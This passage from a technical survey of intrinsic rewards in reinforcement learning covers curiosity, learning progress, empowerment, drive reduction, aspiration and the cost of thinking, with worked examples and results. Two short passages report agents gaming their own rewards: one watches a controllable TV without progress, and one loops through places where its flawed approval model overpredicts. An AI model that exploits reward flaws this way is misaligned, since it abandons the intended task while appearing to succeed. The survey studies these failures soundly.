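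The agent needs only one model, but it also needs a sensible way to measure the distance between its predictions and what it observes. With camera images, small irrelevant details can dominate a pixel-by-pixel comparison. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the error on features, shorter lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each image. They trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, which are a standard test in the field. The agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended.

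In one version, the features came from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. Agents with these features outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games, compared with 70 per cent for agents with features from a random, untrained network. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so curiosity and the score favour the same behaviour. Losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, which gives a curious agent a reason to stay alive. But in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players through new sights, so these results may not carry over to environments not designed for exploration.

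Prediction error fails as an internal reward when the agent is watching a screen that shows random images, which is known as the *noisy-TV problem*. The agent can never predict the next image, so the reward never fades. Features based on the agent's own actions should help, because they tend to leave out whatever the agent can't affect. However, when Burda and colleagues put a television that the agent could control in a maze, they found that the agent could keep rewarding itself without making any progress.

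### Learning progress

An agent paid for improvement has no such reason to stay. In Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, the agent stores its whole history along with a model that compresses it. A model that predicts well has to record only its mistakes, so better predictions mean a shorter record. The reward is the number of bits saved when the model improves:

i = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

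C is the number of bits needed to encode the history. A dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring on this measure because the agent already predicts the room perfectly and will never get better at predicting the noise.

Suppose a one-pixel screen turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5. An agent rewarded for prediction error receives 0.5 at every step it watches the screen, and nothing in a room it has learned to predict. An agent rewarded for learning progress receives nothing from the screen once its model has settled at 0.5, because further learning can't reduce the average error. It gets more reward by going where its predictions are still improving.

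Rewarding learning progress only works if the agent tests the old and new models on enough data. Suppose it sees a white pixel and moves its prediction from 0.5 to 0.55. Its error on white pixels falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which looks like progress of 0.05. But its error on black pixels rises from 0.5 to 0.55, so its average error over the two is unchanged. An agent that checked only the latest pixel would keep receiving a reward of about 0.05 per step without learning anything. Checking the whole history avoids this mistake but takes a lot of computation. After 10,000 steps, each new reward requires 10,000 predictions from each model.

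An agent rewarded for learning progress can waste time even if its progress is measured perfectly, because many things are learnable but useless. For example, a robot could spend weeks getting better at predicting the scratches on the workshop floor. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past helps with later tasks, and explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

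### Visit counts and novelty

An agent can also seek novelty without predicting anything, by counting how often it has been in each state. A standard bonus is

i = 1/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. In a small world the agent needs only a table of counts. With camera images the table is useless, because almost every image is new in some detail. *Pseudo-count* methods replace it with a model of how probable each image is, given the earlier ones, and derive something like a count from that.

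*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler substitute, *random network distillation*. One network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its output on the images that the agent sees. The bonus is the second network's error, which is small for familiar images and larger for unfamiliar ones. The agent doesn't have to predict what will happen next, so a random choice among familiar images no longer produces a large bonus.

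An exploration bonus can still trap an agent if new images never run out. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a bonus that would not keep an agent in front of a television switching between a few preset images, but could keep it there forever if the television kept showing new ones. Any bonus based on image counts has the same problem. Counting positions instead avoids this trap, but the designer must then know in advance which part of the observation matters.

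### Information gain

*Information gain* is the change in the agent's beliefs. The agent gives each hypothesis θ about the world a probability p(θ), and updates it to p(θ | o) after an observation o. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

i = Σ p(θ | o) log [p(θ | o) / p(θ)]

The sum runs over all hypotheses. If the robot thinks a storeroom is equally likely to be stocked or empty, looking inside tells it which is true and earns 1 bit. A clue that raises the probability of "stocked" from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.53 bits. A screen the robot already knows is random earns nothing, because no image changes its beliefs.

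Exact updating is practical only for small sets of hypotheses. *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Latyshev and Panov, 2023) reviews the substitutes that researchers use with neural networks. Some methods compare a model's predictions before and after an update. Others train several models and reward the agent for visiting places where the models disagree. On a random screen, the models should all come to predict the same average, so their disagreement should fade, but the agent has to train all of them.

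The formula rewards a change of belief whether or not the new belief is more accurate. If the storeroom is stocked and a misleading clue raises the robot's probability of "empty" to 0.9, the robot still earns 0.53 bits. The agent also can't gain information about a pattern that none of its hypotheses describes. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal digits of π, which a short program can compute but which look random to a simple statistical learner. Such an agent would treat them much like a screen of noise.

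### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures how far an agent's actions determine where it ends up. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

empowerment(s) = max I(a; s′ | s)

Here a is a sequence of K actions starting in state s, and s′ is the state after the last action. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the actions reveals about the final state. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences.

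When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. With K = 1, the workshop robot can reach two states from the dock, by waiting or going forward, so its empowerment there is 1 bit. From the corridor it can reach three, which gives 1.58 bits. A robot rewarded for empowerment would therefore leave the dock, but it would have no reason to pick up a can, because that ends the run and leaves it with no options.

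A random screen adds nothing to empowerment, because the agent's actions don't determine the image. But a television with 100 channels and a remote control gives the agent 6.64 bits of empowerment if the state includes the picture, because one press can produce any of 100 states.

Computing empowerment is hard because the agent needs the probability of every outcome of every action sequence, and four actions over ten steps give more than a million sequences. The usual algorithm enumerates the possibilities, so it works only in small worlds. Mohamed and Rezende train a network to guess which actions the agent took from the states at the start and end. The more accurate these guesses can be, the more the actions must have determined the result. This method gives a lower bound on empowerment, which they could compute directly from images. The reward still doesn't depend on anything more than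 K steps away.

### Expected free energy

*Active inference*, a theory of brain and behaviour developed mainly by Karl Friston, combines outcomes and information in one quantity. An agent in this theory picks the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*. With the sign reversed, so that higher is better, the payoff of a plan is

E[log p*(o)] + expected information gain

where p*(o) is the probability that the agent's preferences assign to outcome o. A preferred outcome is one to which p* gives a high probability.

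Suppose the robot's preferences give 0.9 to finding a can and 0.1 to finding none. The familiar storeroom has a can 80 per cent of the time, and the robot has nothing more to learn there. With natural logarithms, the payoff of going there is 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.54. A new storeroom is equally likely to always have cans or never have them. The same calculation gives −1.20 for the new room, but a visit adds an expected information gain of ln 2, or 0.69. The total is −0.51, so the robot tries the new room. If its preferences were 0.99 and 0.01, the payoffs would be −0.93 for the familiar room and −1.61 for the new one, and the robot would choose the familiar room.

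The formula has no mixing weight because both terms are in units of information. The preferences set the balance instead, since sharper preferences make outcomes count for more relative to information.

Supporters and critics of active inference disagree about whether this sum follows from first principles. In the theory, free energy is a bound on how improbable an agent's observations are under its own model, and perception reduces it. In *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), Friston and colleagues argue that such an agent must also expect itself to choose plans that will keep free energy low, since any other expectation would contradict its own nature. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley reply that the most direct extension of free energy into the future is a different quantity, which discourages information gain. Expected free energy equals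 that quantity minus the information gain, so on their account curiosity is built into the definition rather than derived from the theory.

The algebra supports the critics on this point, although someone could still derive the formula from other assumptions. Engineers can use the formula either way, but without a valid derivation, giving the two terms equal weight is a design choice like any other weighting.

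### The Atari experiments

Most of the early large-scale evidence on exploration bonuses comes from Atari games, particularly Montezuma's Revenge. A player of this game must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so an agent that acts at random hardly ever finds a reward to learn from. Burda and colleagues added the random network distillation bonus to the game score and estimated the value of each separately. To their knowledge, their agent was the first to beat the average human score on this game without demonstrations or access to the game's underlying state. It occasionally completed the first level.

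*Agent57* (2020), by Badia and colleagues, went further. Their agent learned a family of policies, from strongly exploratory ones to ones that only sought points, and a separate learner chose which of them to follow as training went on. It was the first agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set, but it needed a huge amount of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares it with a successor called MEME after different numbers of game frames:

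| Game | Agent57, 1 billion | Agent57, 90 billion | MEME, 200 million | MEME, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 3,094 | 252,890 | 41,049 | 83,683 |
| Asterix | 2,778 | 763,477 | 861,781 | 769,804 |
| Beam Rider | 2,057 | 283,845 | 68,535 | 51,870 |
| Boxing | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At 60 frames a second, 90 billion frames is about 48 years of continuous play. MEME learned much faster, but after a billion frames its scores on Alien and Beam Rider were still far below Agent57's final scores.

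Scores like these can't separate the effect of a bonus from the effects of the rest of the agent. To isolate the bonuses, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) attached several of them to the same learning algorithm in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* and compared them with a much simpler rule, which takes a random action now and then. The bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge but gave no meaningful advantage over the simple rule across the other hard games. On easier games, the methods that did best on Montezuma's Revenge often did worse than the simple rule. Much of the apparent progress in exploration had therefore come from a single game, and some of it probably came from better learning algorithms rather than better bonuses.

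### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, return to learning progress and look for a cheaper way to measure it. They start from the total improvement over everything the agent has seen. When the agent adds up these improvements over a whole run, most of the terms cancel. For example, if the error on one transition falls from 5 to 3 and then to 2, the improvements are 2 and 1, and their sum is the first error minus the last. If later improvements count as much as earlier ones, the agent can therefore use the reward

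i = current error − error that will remain after training

The agent doesn't know the remaining error in advance, so a second network learns to estimate it from the model's errors just after each update. Older formulas are special cases of this reward. It equals plain prediction error if the remaining error is set to zero, and one-step learning progress if the remaining error is set to the error just after the latest update.

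The test of this idea uses a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts at the boundary, on the random side, and moves for 35,000 steps. The score is its model's average error on the learnable left half, so lower is better.

| Internal reward | Final error, mean of five runs |
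|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation on the pictures | 6.84 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above the estimated remainder | 1.86 |
| Error above the true remainder | 1.74 |

A model that guessed 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the left half. The agent rewarded for one-step progress avoided this problem but did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to noise, because a single observation gives a poor estimate of the error that will remain. Rewards based on visit counts did worse still, since they are just as large for cells where there is nothing to learn. Random movement is a strong baseline on an open grid, where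 an agent easily wanders into the learnable half. The experiment measured only the accuracy of the agent's model, so it doesn't show that the new reward would help an agent earn more external reward.

Other recent work takes the bonus from a language model. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Quadros, Silva and Alves, 2025) trains an agent that must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid, and that receives external reward only at the end. At each step, a program described the objects in view to the language model LLaMA 3.2 and asked it to rate, from 0 to 10, how much the new state helped with the goal. The agent's payoff was a weighted sum of this rating, a novelty bonus and the external reward.

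An agent with no bonus failed to learn. Agents with only the novelty bonus averaged a reward of about 0.2 to 0.3, and those with both bonuses averaged about 0.3 to 0.4. Each average comes from three runs, which varied widely. One run with both bonuses almost completely failed, and the best run used only the novelty bonus. These are too few runs to show that the language model helped.

Quadros and colleagues call the rating intrinsic, but by the dependence test it is closer to an external reward. The language model doesn't change as the agent learns, so the same view always gets the same rating. The rating can guide the agent towards a key on its first visit, which no novelty bonus can do, but a wrong rating won't fade. A separate literature covers the use of internal rewards to train language models themselves.

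### Keeping curiosity separate from reward

The standard approach is to add the bonus to the external reward, but Latyshev and Panov point out that this biases the original task. One solution is to correct the bonus so that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Another is to use a separate policy for exploration, which gathers experience using internal reward alone, while a second policy learns the task.

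Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, also keep the two apart. The dilemma in their title is that an agent must choose between the best option it knows and others that might prove better. They argue that it arises only because people assume that exploration also has to serve external reward. They treat curiosity as a goal of its own, and their agent pursues one goal at a time by a simple rule:

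seek reward if R ≥ E − η, otherwise explore

R is the last external reward, E is the value of the last piece of information, and η is a boredom threshold. With R = 0.2, E = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the agent explores. Once E falls to 0.25, it seeks external reward.

E measures how much an observation changes the agent's memory, whether or not the agent has learned anything true or useful. The method relies on boredom to deal with white noise, on the assumption that repeating the same observation eventually brings E below the threshold. But a random screen may never show the same image twice, so this assumption doesn't guarantee that the agent will get bored with it.

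In simulations, they compared their agent with others on *bandit* tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payouts. Its total reward matched or slightly exceeded that of the other agents on most tasks. It did much better on one task where the payout of the best option fell over the first 20 trials before recovering, while the other exploration strategies did little better than chance. Their agent was also less sensitive to its settings. In a foraging task, it reached the maximum of 200 sooner than an agent that learned from a mixture of reward and bonus, though both reached it.

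Peterson and Verstynen concede that they have replaced a problem nobody can solve with a related one that can be solved. They also assume, as a conjecture, that reward and information are equally important, and they have no way to derive the right boredom threshold. Their rule compares R with E, so it needs a common scale just as a weighted sum does. If the designer counts each can as 10 instead of 1, the robot will spend less time exploring. In the full version of their theory, the agent adds up the larger of E and R at each step and maximises the total. This total is still a single number, so their proposal amounts to another mixing rule.

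### Rewards for the agent's own knowledge

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, object that curiosity and similar rewards remain centred on the environment. Such rewards push the agent to visit every state or to model its present surroundings more accurately, and what it learns may not be useful elsewhere. The paper extends the objection to empowerment with an example from the game Minecraft. An agent in a forest might gain control over its surroundings by building a wooden fortress suited to the local terrain. The fortress would be useless if the agent moved to a desert, but knowledge of materials and building techniques would still help.

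They propose *representational empowerment*, which applies the empowerment formula to the agent's knowledge:

max I(Z′; ω | Z)

Z is a library of what the agent knows, such as a set of small programs. ω is a sequence of edits to the library, and Z′ is the library that results. The reward is high if the agent can turn its library into many different forms and predict which edits produce which form. In the paper's example, an agent that plays melodies has one program for raising the pitch and another for lowering it, and could merge them into a general program that does both. A large neural network that could produce any melody would earn a low reward, because small changes to it have unpredictable effects.

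The proposal still has some of the problems it is meant to solve. A library can be easy to rearrange in many ways even if none of the arrangements is useful, and the score depends on which edits the designer allows. Zhou and colleagues limit the first problem by considering only new programs that have already proved useful in a task, so external reward helps determine which programs are selected. They also criticise intrinsically motivated agents for developing knowledge only as far as it serves a scalar reward, but the part of their own agent that manages the library also maximises a scalar reward.

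## Which internal rewards come from the agent's own condition and running costs?

Curiosity and empowerment depend on what an agent knows about its surroundings or can do in them. Other internal rewards can depend on the agent's own condition, such as whether it is short of energy, disappointed, close to a goal or in the middle of a long calculation. Unlike novelty rewards, these needn't fade as the agent learns, because hunger returns after every meal and each new decision takes new computation.

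### Bodily needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, join Hull's drive theory to reinforcement learning. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose, water or temperature, has a current level h and a set point h*, its ideal level. The agent's *drive* measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

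D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the regulated quantities, and the exponents n and m are free parameters. The reward from an outcome is the fall in drive that it brings about:

i = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose energy is the only quantity, its set point is 10, and a meal adds 2. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance from the set point.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
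|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same meal is worth five times as much to the hungry agent as to the nearly sated one, and it gives a negative reward to an agent that is already full. If n and m were equal, the drive would be the plain distance, and the meal would be worth 2 to both the hungry and nearly sated agents. Keramati and Gutkin therefore require n to be greater than m.

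They also require m to be greater than 1, which makes needs compete. If the agent with energy 4 is also 6 units short of water, its drive falls from 50.9 to 39.4 when it eats, so thirst cuts the reward of the meal from 20 to 11.5. A weighted sum with a separate term for each need couldn't produce this effect. The formula also makes a hungry agent cautious. At energy 4, a certain meal of 2 earns 20, while an even chance of 4 or nothing earns 16 on average. Several of these properties match results from animal experiments. For example, hungrier rats work harder for food, and hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

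Adding up the rewards over time gives

return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start. An agent that maximises this return also minimises the discounted sum of its later drives, so seeking reward and keeping the body stable come to the same thing. Without discounting, the rewards cancel and only the first and last drives matter. Going from a drive of 36 to 4 earns 32 whether the agent passes through 16 or through a dangerous 64. With γ = 0.9, the safe route earns 30.8 and the dangerous one 26.

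Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount future rewards. But their argument assumes that reward is a change in drive. An animal that received a penalty equal to its drive at every moment would avoid the dangerous route without discounting.

They tested the theory by simulating animal experiments and comparing the simulated patterns with the real ones, which is weaker evidence than a statistical fit. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agents learned the same response, because a smaller drop in temperature means a smaller penalty. Classical drive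 theory had trouble explaining such behaviour, since the animal disturbs its own balance before it has any need.

In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then switched that key off and introduced a yellow one. For some animals, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth. They soon began pecking it regularly, then slowed down as their thirst passed. For others, it delivered the same amount of water straight to the stomach, and they never began pecking it regularly, even though water satisfied thirst equally well by either route.

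To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin propose that the reward depends on an estimate of how the food or water will affect the body, based on its taste and feel in the mouth, while its actual effect determines the body's state. Water that bypasses the mouth would then relieve thirst without rewarding the act that produced it. The simulation reproduced both results, but they had set the estimate to the true amount for water in the mouth and to zero for water in the stomach. The model therefore shows that such an estimate would be enough to explain the data, but it doesn't show that animals compute one.

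Such an estimate can be wrong. Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no energy, so an agent that judges food by taste will overvalue it. For foods rich in fat, sugar or salt, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus that doesn't depend on need. If this bonus is 5 in the example above, an agent at its set point gets a reward of −4 + 5 = 1 from another meal, so it eats. A further meal would give 4 − 16 + 5 = −7, so the agent stops with its energy at 12, above the set point. In the simulations, agents with access to such food also settled above the set point.

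An agent can learn to avoid dangerous states without entering them. In a simulation of 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point, none went beyond 61 units in 1,500 trials. Each step away from the set point brought a penalty, so the agents learned to turn back early. But every action moved them by only one unit, and an agent that could pass a fatal limit in a single action would not get these earlier penalties.

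Later work has extended the theory. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds an account of how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's state, and *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the appetite for salt.

### Expectations and aspirations

People often judge an outcome by what they expected or hoped for, and soon get used to improvements. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether this habit could help an agent learn. They gave simulated agents the reward

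w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the external reward, Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the action's value, and ρ is an aspiration level. With all three weights at 1, an external reward of 1 that follows an estimate of 0.7 and an aspiration of 0.9 is worth 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. If the estimate has risen to 1, the same reward is worth only 1.1.

The expectation term is internal by the dependence test, because it changes as the agent's estimates change. The aspiration term is less clear-cut. In most of the simulations the designer fixed ρ in advance, so r − ρ was the external reward minus a constant. The aspiration term becomes internal when the agent adjusts its own aspirations.

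The agents started in one corner of a grid, with food in the opposite corner. Some cells were poisonous, and some were hard to leave. The agents learned by Q-learning and occasionally moved at random. For each combination of terms, Dubey and colleagues searched for the weights and aspiration level that earned the most external reward. The table gives the average total external reward.

| Setting | External term only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
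|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, food sends the agent to a random cell | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, food sends the agent to a random cell | Very low | Very low | 103 | 130 |

Aspiration helps because it makes the agent explore. All estimates start at zero. An agent with an aspiration of 0.95 receives −0.95 in an empty cell, lowers its estimate for that cell, and then prefers cells it hasn't tried. An agent that receives only the external reward learns nothing from an empty cell and wanders until it finds the food by chance. Aspiration also helps when the food moves, because the agent has much less to unlearn. With γ = 0.99, the value of staying at the food settles at 5 for the agent with an aspiration of 0.95, compared with 100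 for the agent with only the external reward.

Another way to make an agent explore is to start all its estimates too high, so that each cell it tries gives less than it estimated. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison with an aspiration level can't be reduced to this method. However, the two are mathematically equivalent when the level is fixed and the task has no final state. If an agent learns from r − ρ and starts at zero, adding ρ/(1 − γ) to each of its estimates gives exactly the estimates of an agent that learns from r and starts at ρ/(1 − γ). With ρ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, that starting value is 90. The difference Dubey and colleagues found may come from the starting values they tried.

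A badly chosen aspiration can keep an agent from seeking the food. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 gets a reward of 0.1 in every empty cell, so it may never look for the food. In the large grid, agents with only the aspiration term came to avoid the food, because eating it sent them back to cells whose values they had lowered many times. Some of them took three steps to reach food that was one step away. The expectation term prevented this, because an agent that expects −1 from a cell and receives 0 gets a positive reward. Lowering the aspiration by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life also helped.

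Dubey and colleagues tentatively treat the combined reward as the agent's momentary happiness. On this reading, the agents that earned the most external reward were moderately unhappy, while agents with very low aspirations were content and did badly. The simulations show how dissatisfaction could help a learner that explores crudely, but not that human dissatisfaction evolved for that reason.

### Pain as a belief

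Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, add a fourth term to this reward, −w₄b, where b is the probability the agent gives to being in pain. The agent doesn't observe pain directly. It treats each step as "noxious" if the other three terms add up to less than zero and as "harmless" otherwise, and infers from the sequence whether it is in pain. The inference uses a *hidden Markov model*, which estimates an unseen state from how likely the state is to change and how likely each observation is in each state. Petrowski and Gašić compared two such models:

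| Probability | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|
| Pain continues at the next step | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Pain starts at the next step | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Noxious observation when in pain | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Noxious observation when not in pain | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With the normal model, the agent's belief that it is in pain is about 0.05 after a run of harmless steps, jumps to 0.67 after one noxious step, and levels off at 0.75 if noxious steps continue. With the chronic model, a noxious observation is equally likely with or without pain, so the belief stays at about 0.78 whatever the agent observes.

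The agents lived in a 7 × 7 grid where food gave 1 and every other cell gave 0. In one version the food stayed put for the agent's whole life of 2,500 steps. In the other the agent lived for 5,000 steps, and the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. For each combination of terms, Petrowski and Gašić searched for the best-performing agent and averaged its external reward over 300 runs. These are the results with moving food:

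| Other terms in the reward | No pain term | Normal pain | Chronic pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| External only | 1,587 | 3,102 | 4,143 |
| Expectation only | 2,371 | 3,896 | 4,198 |
| External and expectation | 2,371 | 3,814 | 4,215 |
| Aspiration only | 4,171 | 4,173 | 4,178 |
| Expectation and aspiration | 4,194 | 4,223 | 4,235 |

Adding the pain term to agents with only the external term nearly doubled their score in some cases and more than doubled it in others. Agents that already had an aspiration term gained 5 per cent or less. The pain term also gave the search several times as many candidates to choose from, so the smallest gains may partly reflect luck. When the food stayed in one place, the normal and chronic models performed about equally well.

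The first row of the table doesn't support Petrowski and Gašić's claim that the gains come from the agent's awareness of its own state. No cell in that row has a negative external reward, so the other terms can't fall below zero and every step is harmless. Even the normal belief therefore stays at about 0.05, and both the normal and the chronic model amount to a constant penalty. The best chronic agent in that row had a weight of 0.7 on external reward and 0.9 on pain, so it received 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 at the food and −0.7 everywhere else. Apart from scale, this is the reward of an agent with an aspiration level of 1. The best agent with only an aspiration term had exactly that level and a similar score.

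Petrowski and Gašić note that the chronic model resembles a fixed aspiration. They also compare the chronic agent to an addict, because it scores well while its total reward stays negative and it gets relief only at the food. The constant penalty makes the reward negative in every cell without food, and a weight that cancels the penalty at the food only brings the reward there to zero. The normal model's changing belief could matter in the rows where the other terms go negative, but in those rows the constant penalty did better when the food moved.

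### Goals

An aspiration level is a standard for how much reward is enough. People also seem to reward themselves for success as such. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, propose that the reward people learn from is

ω·g + (1 − ω)·r

where r is the points received, and g is 1 if the person chose the best option available and 0 otherwise. This is a convex combination, with ω as the weight on the internal part. They put both parts on one scale, so that reaching the goal is worth as much as the largest number of points.

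The proposal is meant to explain a common mistake. In an earlier experiment, 800 people learned to choose between pairs of symbols. One symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time, an average of 2.5, but was the worse of its pair. Another gave 1 point three-quarters of the time, an average of 0.75, and was the better of its pair. When these two later appeared together, participants chose the first only 42 per cent of the time, although it was worth more.

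The leading explanation was *range adaptation*, in which people rescale each outcome between the worst and best outcomes in its context. An outcome of 50 in a context running from 14 to 86 would always count as 0.5. To separate the two explanations, Molinaro and Collins taught 50 people about two sets of three symbols, each with a low, a middle and a high symbol worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. In the first set, the middle symbol often appeared with only the low one, so choosing it was often a success. In the second, it often appeared with only the high one, so choosing it was a failure.

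Range adaptation predicts that people will value the two middle symbols equally if they treat each set as one context, but the goal model predicts a difference. Molinaro and Collins estimated an average ω of 0.46. With that value, and 86 points counted as 1, the middle symbol is worth 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.58 = 0.77 next to the low symbol and 0.31 next to the high one. When participants chose between the two middle symbols, they picked the one from the first set 76 per cent of the time. They also rated it at 56 points and the other at 39. Molinaro and Collins had preregistered these predictions, and the result held in a second group of 55.

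Participants might have treated each pair as a separate context, and range adaptation would then predict the same preference. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran another version in which the unavailable symbol and its points stayed on the screen, and the preference remained. In their re-analysis of older experiments, the goal model fitted more people in two data sets, but range adaptation did slightly better in the third. They also inferred the goal signal from people's choices, using a model that assumes everyone's goal was to pick the best symbol. These results are good evidence that people learn from success as well as from points, but not that the brain computes a signal of exactly this form.

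### Approval that outlasts the caregiver

A child may start to share toys because a parent approves, and go on sharing when no one is watching. An ordinary reinforcement learner wouldn't, because behaviour that no longer earns anything disappears. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, suggest that learners build a model of the caregiver's approval and use it as a reward in the caregiver's absence:

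payoff at each step = e + P·s + (1 − P)·i

Here e is the reward from the environment, s is the caregiver's reward, and i is the learner's prediction of s. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. In this report's terms, s is external and i is internal, because i depends on what the learner has learned about the caregiver.

The simulated learner moves around a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles and a green square. It loses 0.045 for each step forward and receives 0.4 from the caregiver when it reaches the square, so a walk of eight steps earns a net reward of only 0.04. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver leaves, and the same walk earns −0.36, while turning on the spot carries no penalty. The ordinary learner soon stopped going to the square, but the learner with an internal model kept going as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed.

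The internal model of approval also let the learner improve at new tasks. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the learner in grids with one obstacle, then moved it to grids with five and let it practise with only its internal reward. It did better than a copy that had stopped learning, and about as well as one that still received the caregiver's reward. Predicting whether a single move deserves approval is easier than planning a whole route, so the model can remain accurate in a new grid where the learner's old habits fail.

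When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the model on a twelfth of the data, the learner found routes that earned more and more internal reward while reaching the square less often. In one case it walked in loops. The prediction errors stopped being random because the learner sought out places where the model predicted too much reward. Reaching the square is also much easier to approve of than kindness or honesty, and the learner could see the whole grid. In a more complex setting, a learner could need far more examples before it could safely rely on its own approval.

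### The cost of thinking

Planning takes time and energy. An agent can take account of this by subtracting a cost c for each step of computation:

net payoff = expected return of the chosen action − c × steps of thinking

The cost is an internal reward with a negative sign, because it depends on how much the agent computes. One more step of thinking is worth taking if it raises the expected return of the agent's choice by more than c:

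E[highest estimate after the step] − highest estimate now > c

Suppose the workshop robot can take route A, which is certain to be worth 5, or route B, which is equally likely to be worth 7 or 1. Without a simulation, it takes A, since B is worth 4 on average. If it first runs a simulation that reveals the value of B, it can take B when B is worth 7 and A otherwise, for an average of (7 + 5)/2 = 6. The simulation is therefore worth running if the reward penalty for running it is less than 1.

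If B were equally likely to be worth 4.5 or 3.5, the simulation would be useless, because the robot would choose A either way. The information gain would be 1 bit in both cases. A robot rewarded for information gain would therefore run both simulations, while a robot that accounts for the computation that thinking uses would run only a simulation that might change its decision. Confidence, which some developers use as a reward for language models, has the same limitation, because low confidence about B doesn't show that thinking more about it would be worthwhile.

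Most simulations are less reliable. If this one gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, a good result raises the estimate of B to 5.8 and a bad one lowers it to 2.2. The robot expects (5.8 + 5)/2 = 5.4 after one run, so the run is worth 0.4. A second run is worth a further 0.32 after a good result, but nothing by itself after a bad one, because even a good second result would only bring the estimate back to 4, still below 5.

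Yet there is a 0.16 probability that two more runs would both be good, which would raise the estimate to 5.8. The expected gain from this possibility is 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.128. If the robot stops as soon as a run comes out badly, it will need 1.32 runs on average, so carrying on is worthwhile at any cost below about 0.097 per run. A robot that looks only one step ahead would stop too early. Looking further ahead would fix this, but it also takes computation, so at some point the agent has to use a rule of thumb without evaluating it.

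The designer also has to avoid penalizing the same delay twice. If the simulation takes one time step and the discount factor is 0.9, the average return of 6 is discounted to 5.4, which is still 0.4 more than the return from taking A at once. The discount already accounts for the delay, so any further penalty should cover only something the return leaves out, such as electricity use.

### Payments between the parts of an agent

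A reward for the whole agent doesn't show which of its parts earned it. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on *classifier systems*, programs made of many simple rules that compete to act. The *bucket brigade* was an early way to divide credit among these rules. Each rule has a numerical strength. When a rule acts, it passes a fixed share of its strength to the rule that triggered it. When an external reward arrives, the rule acting at that moment adds the reward to its strength.

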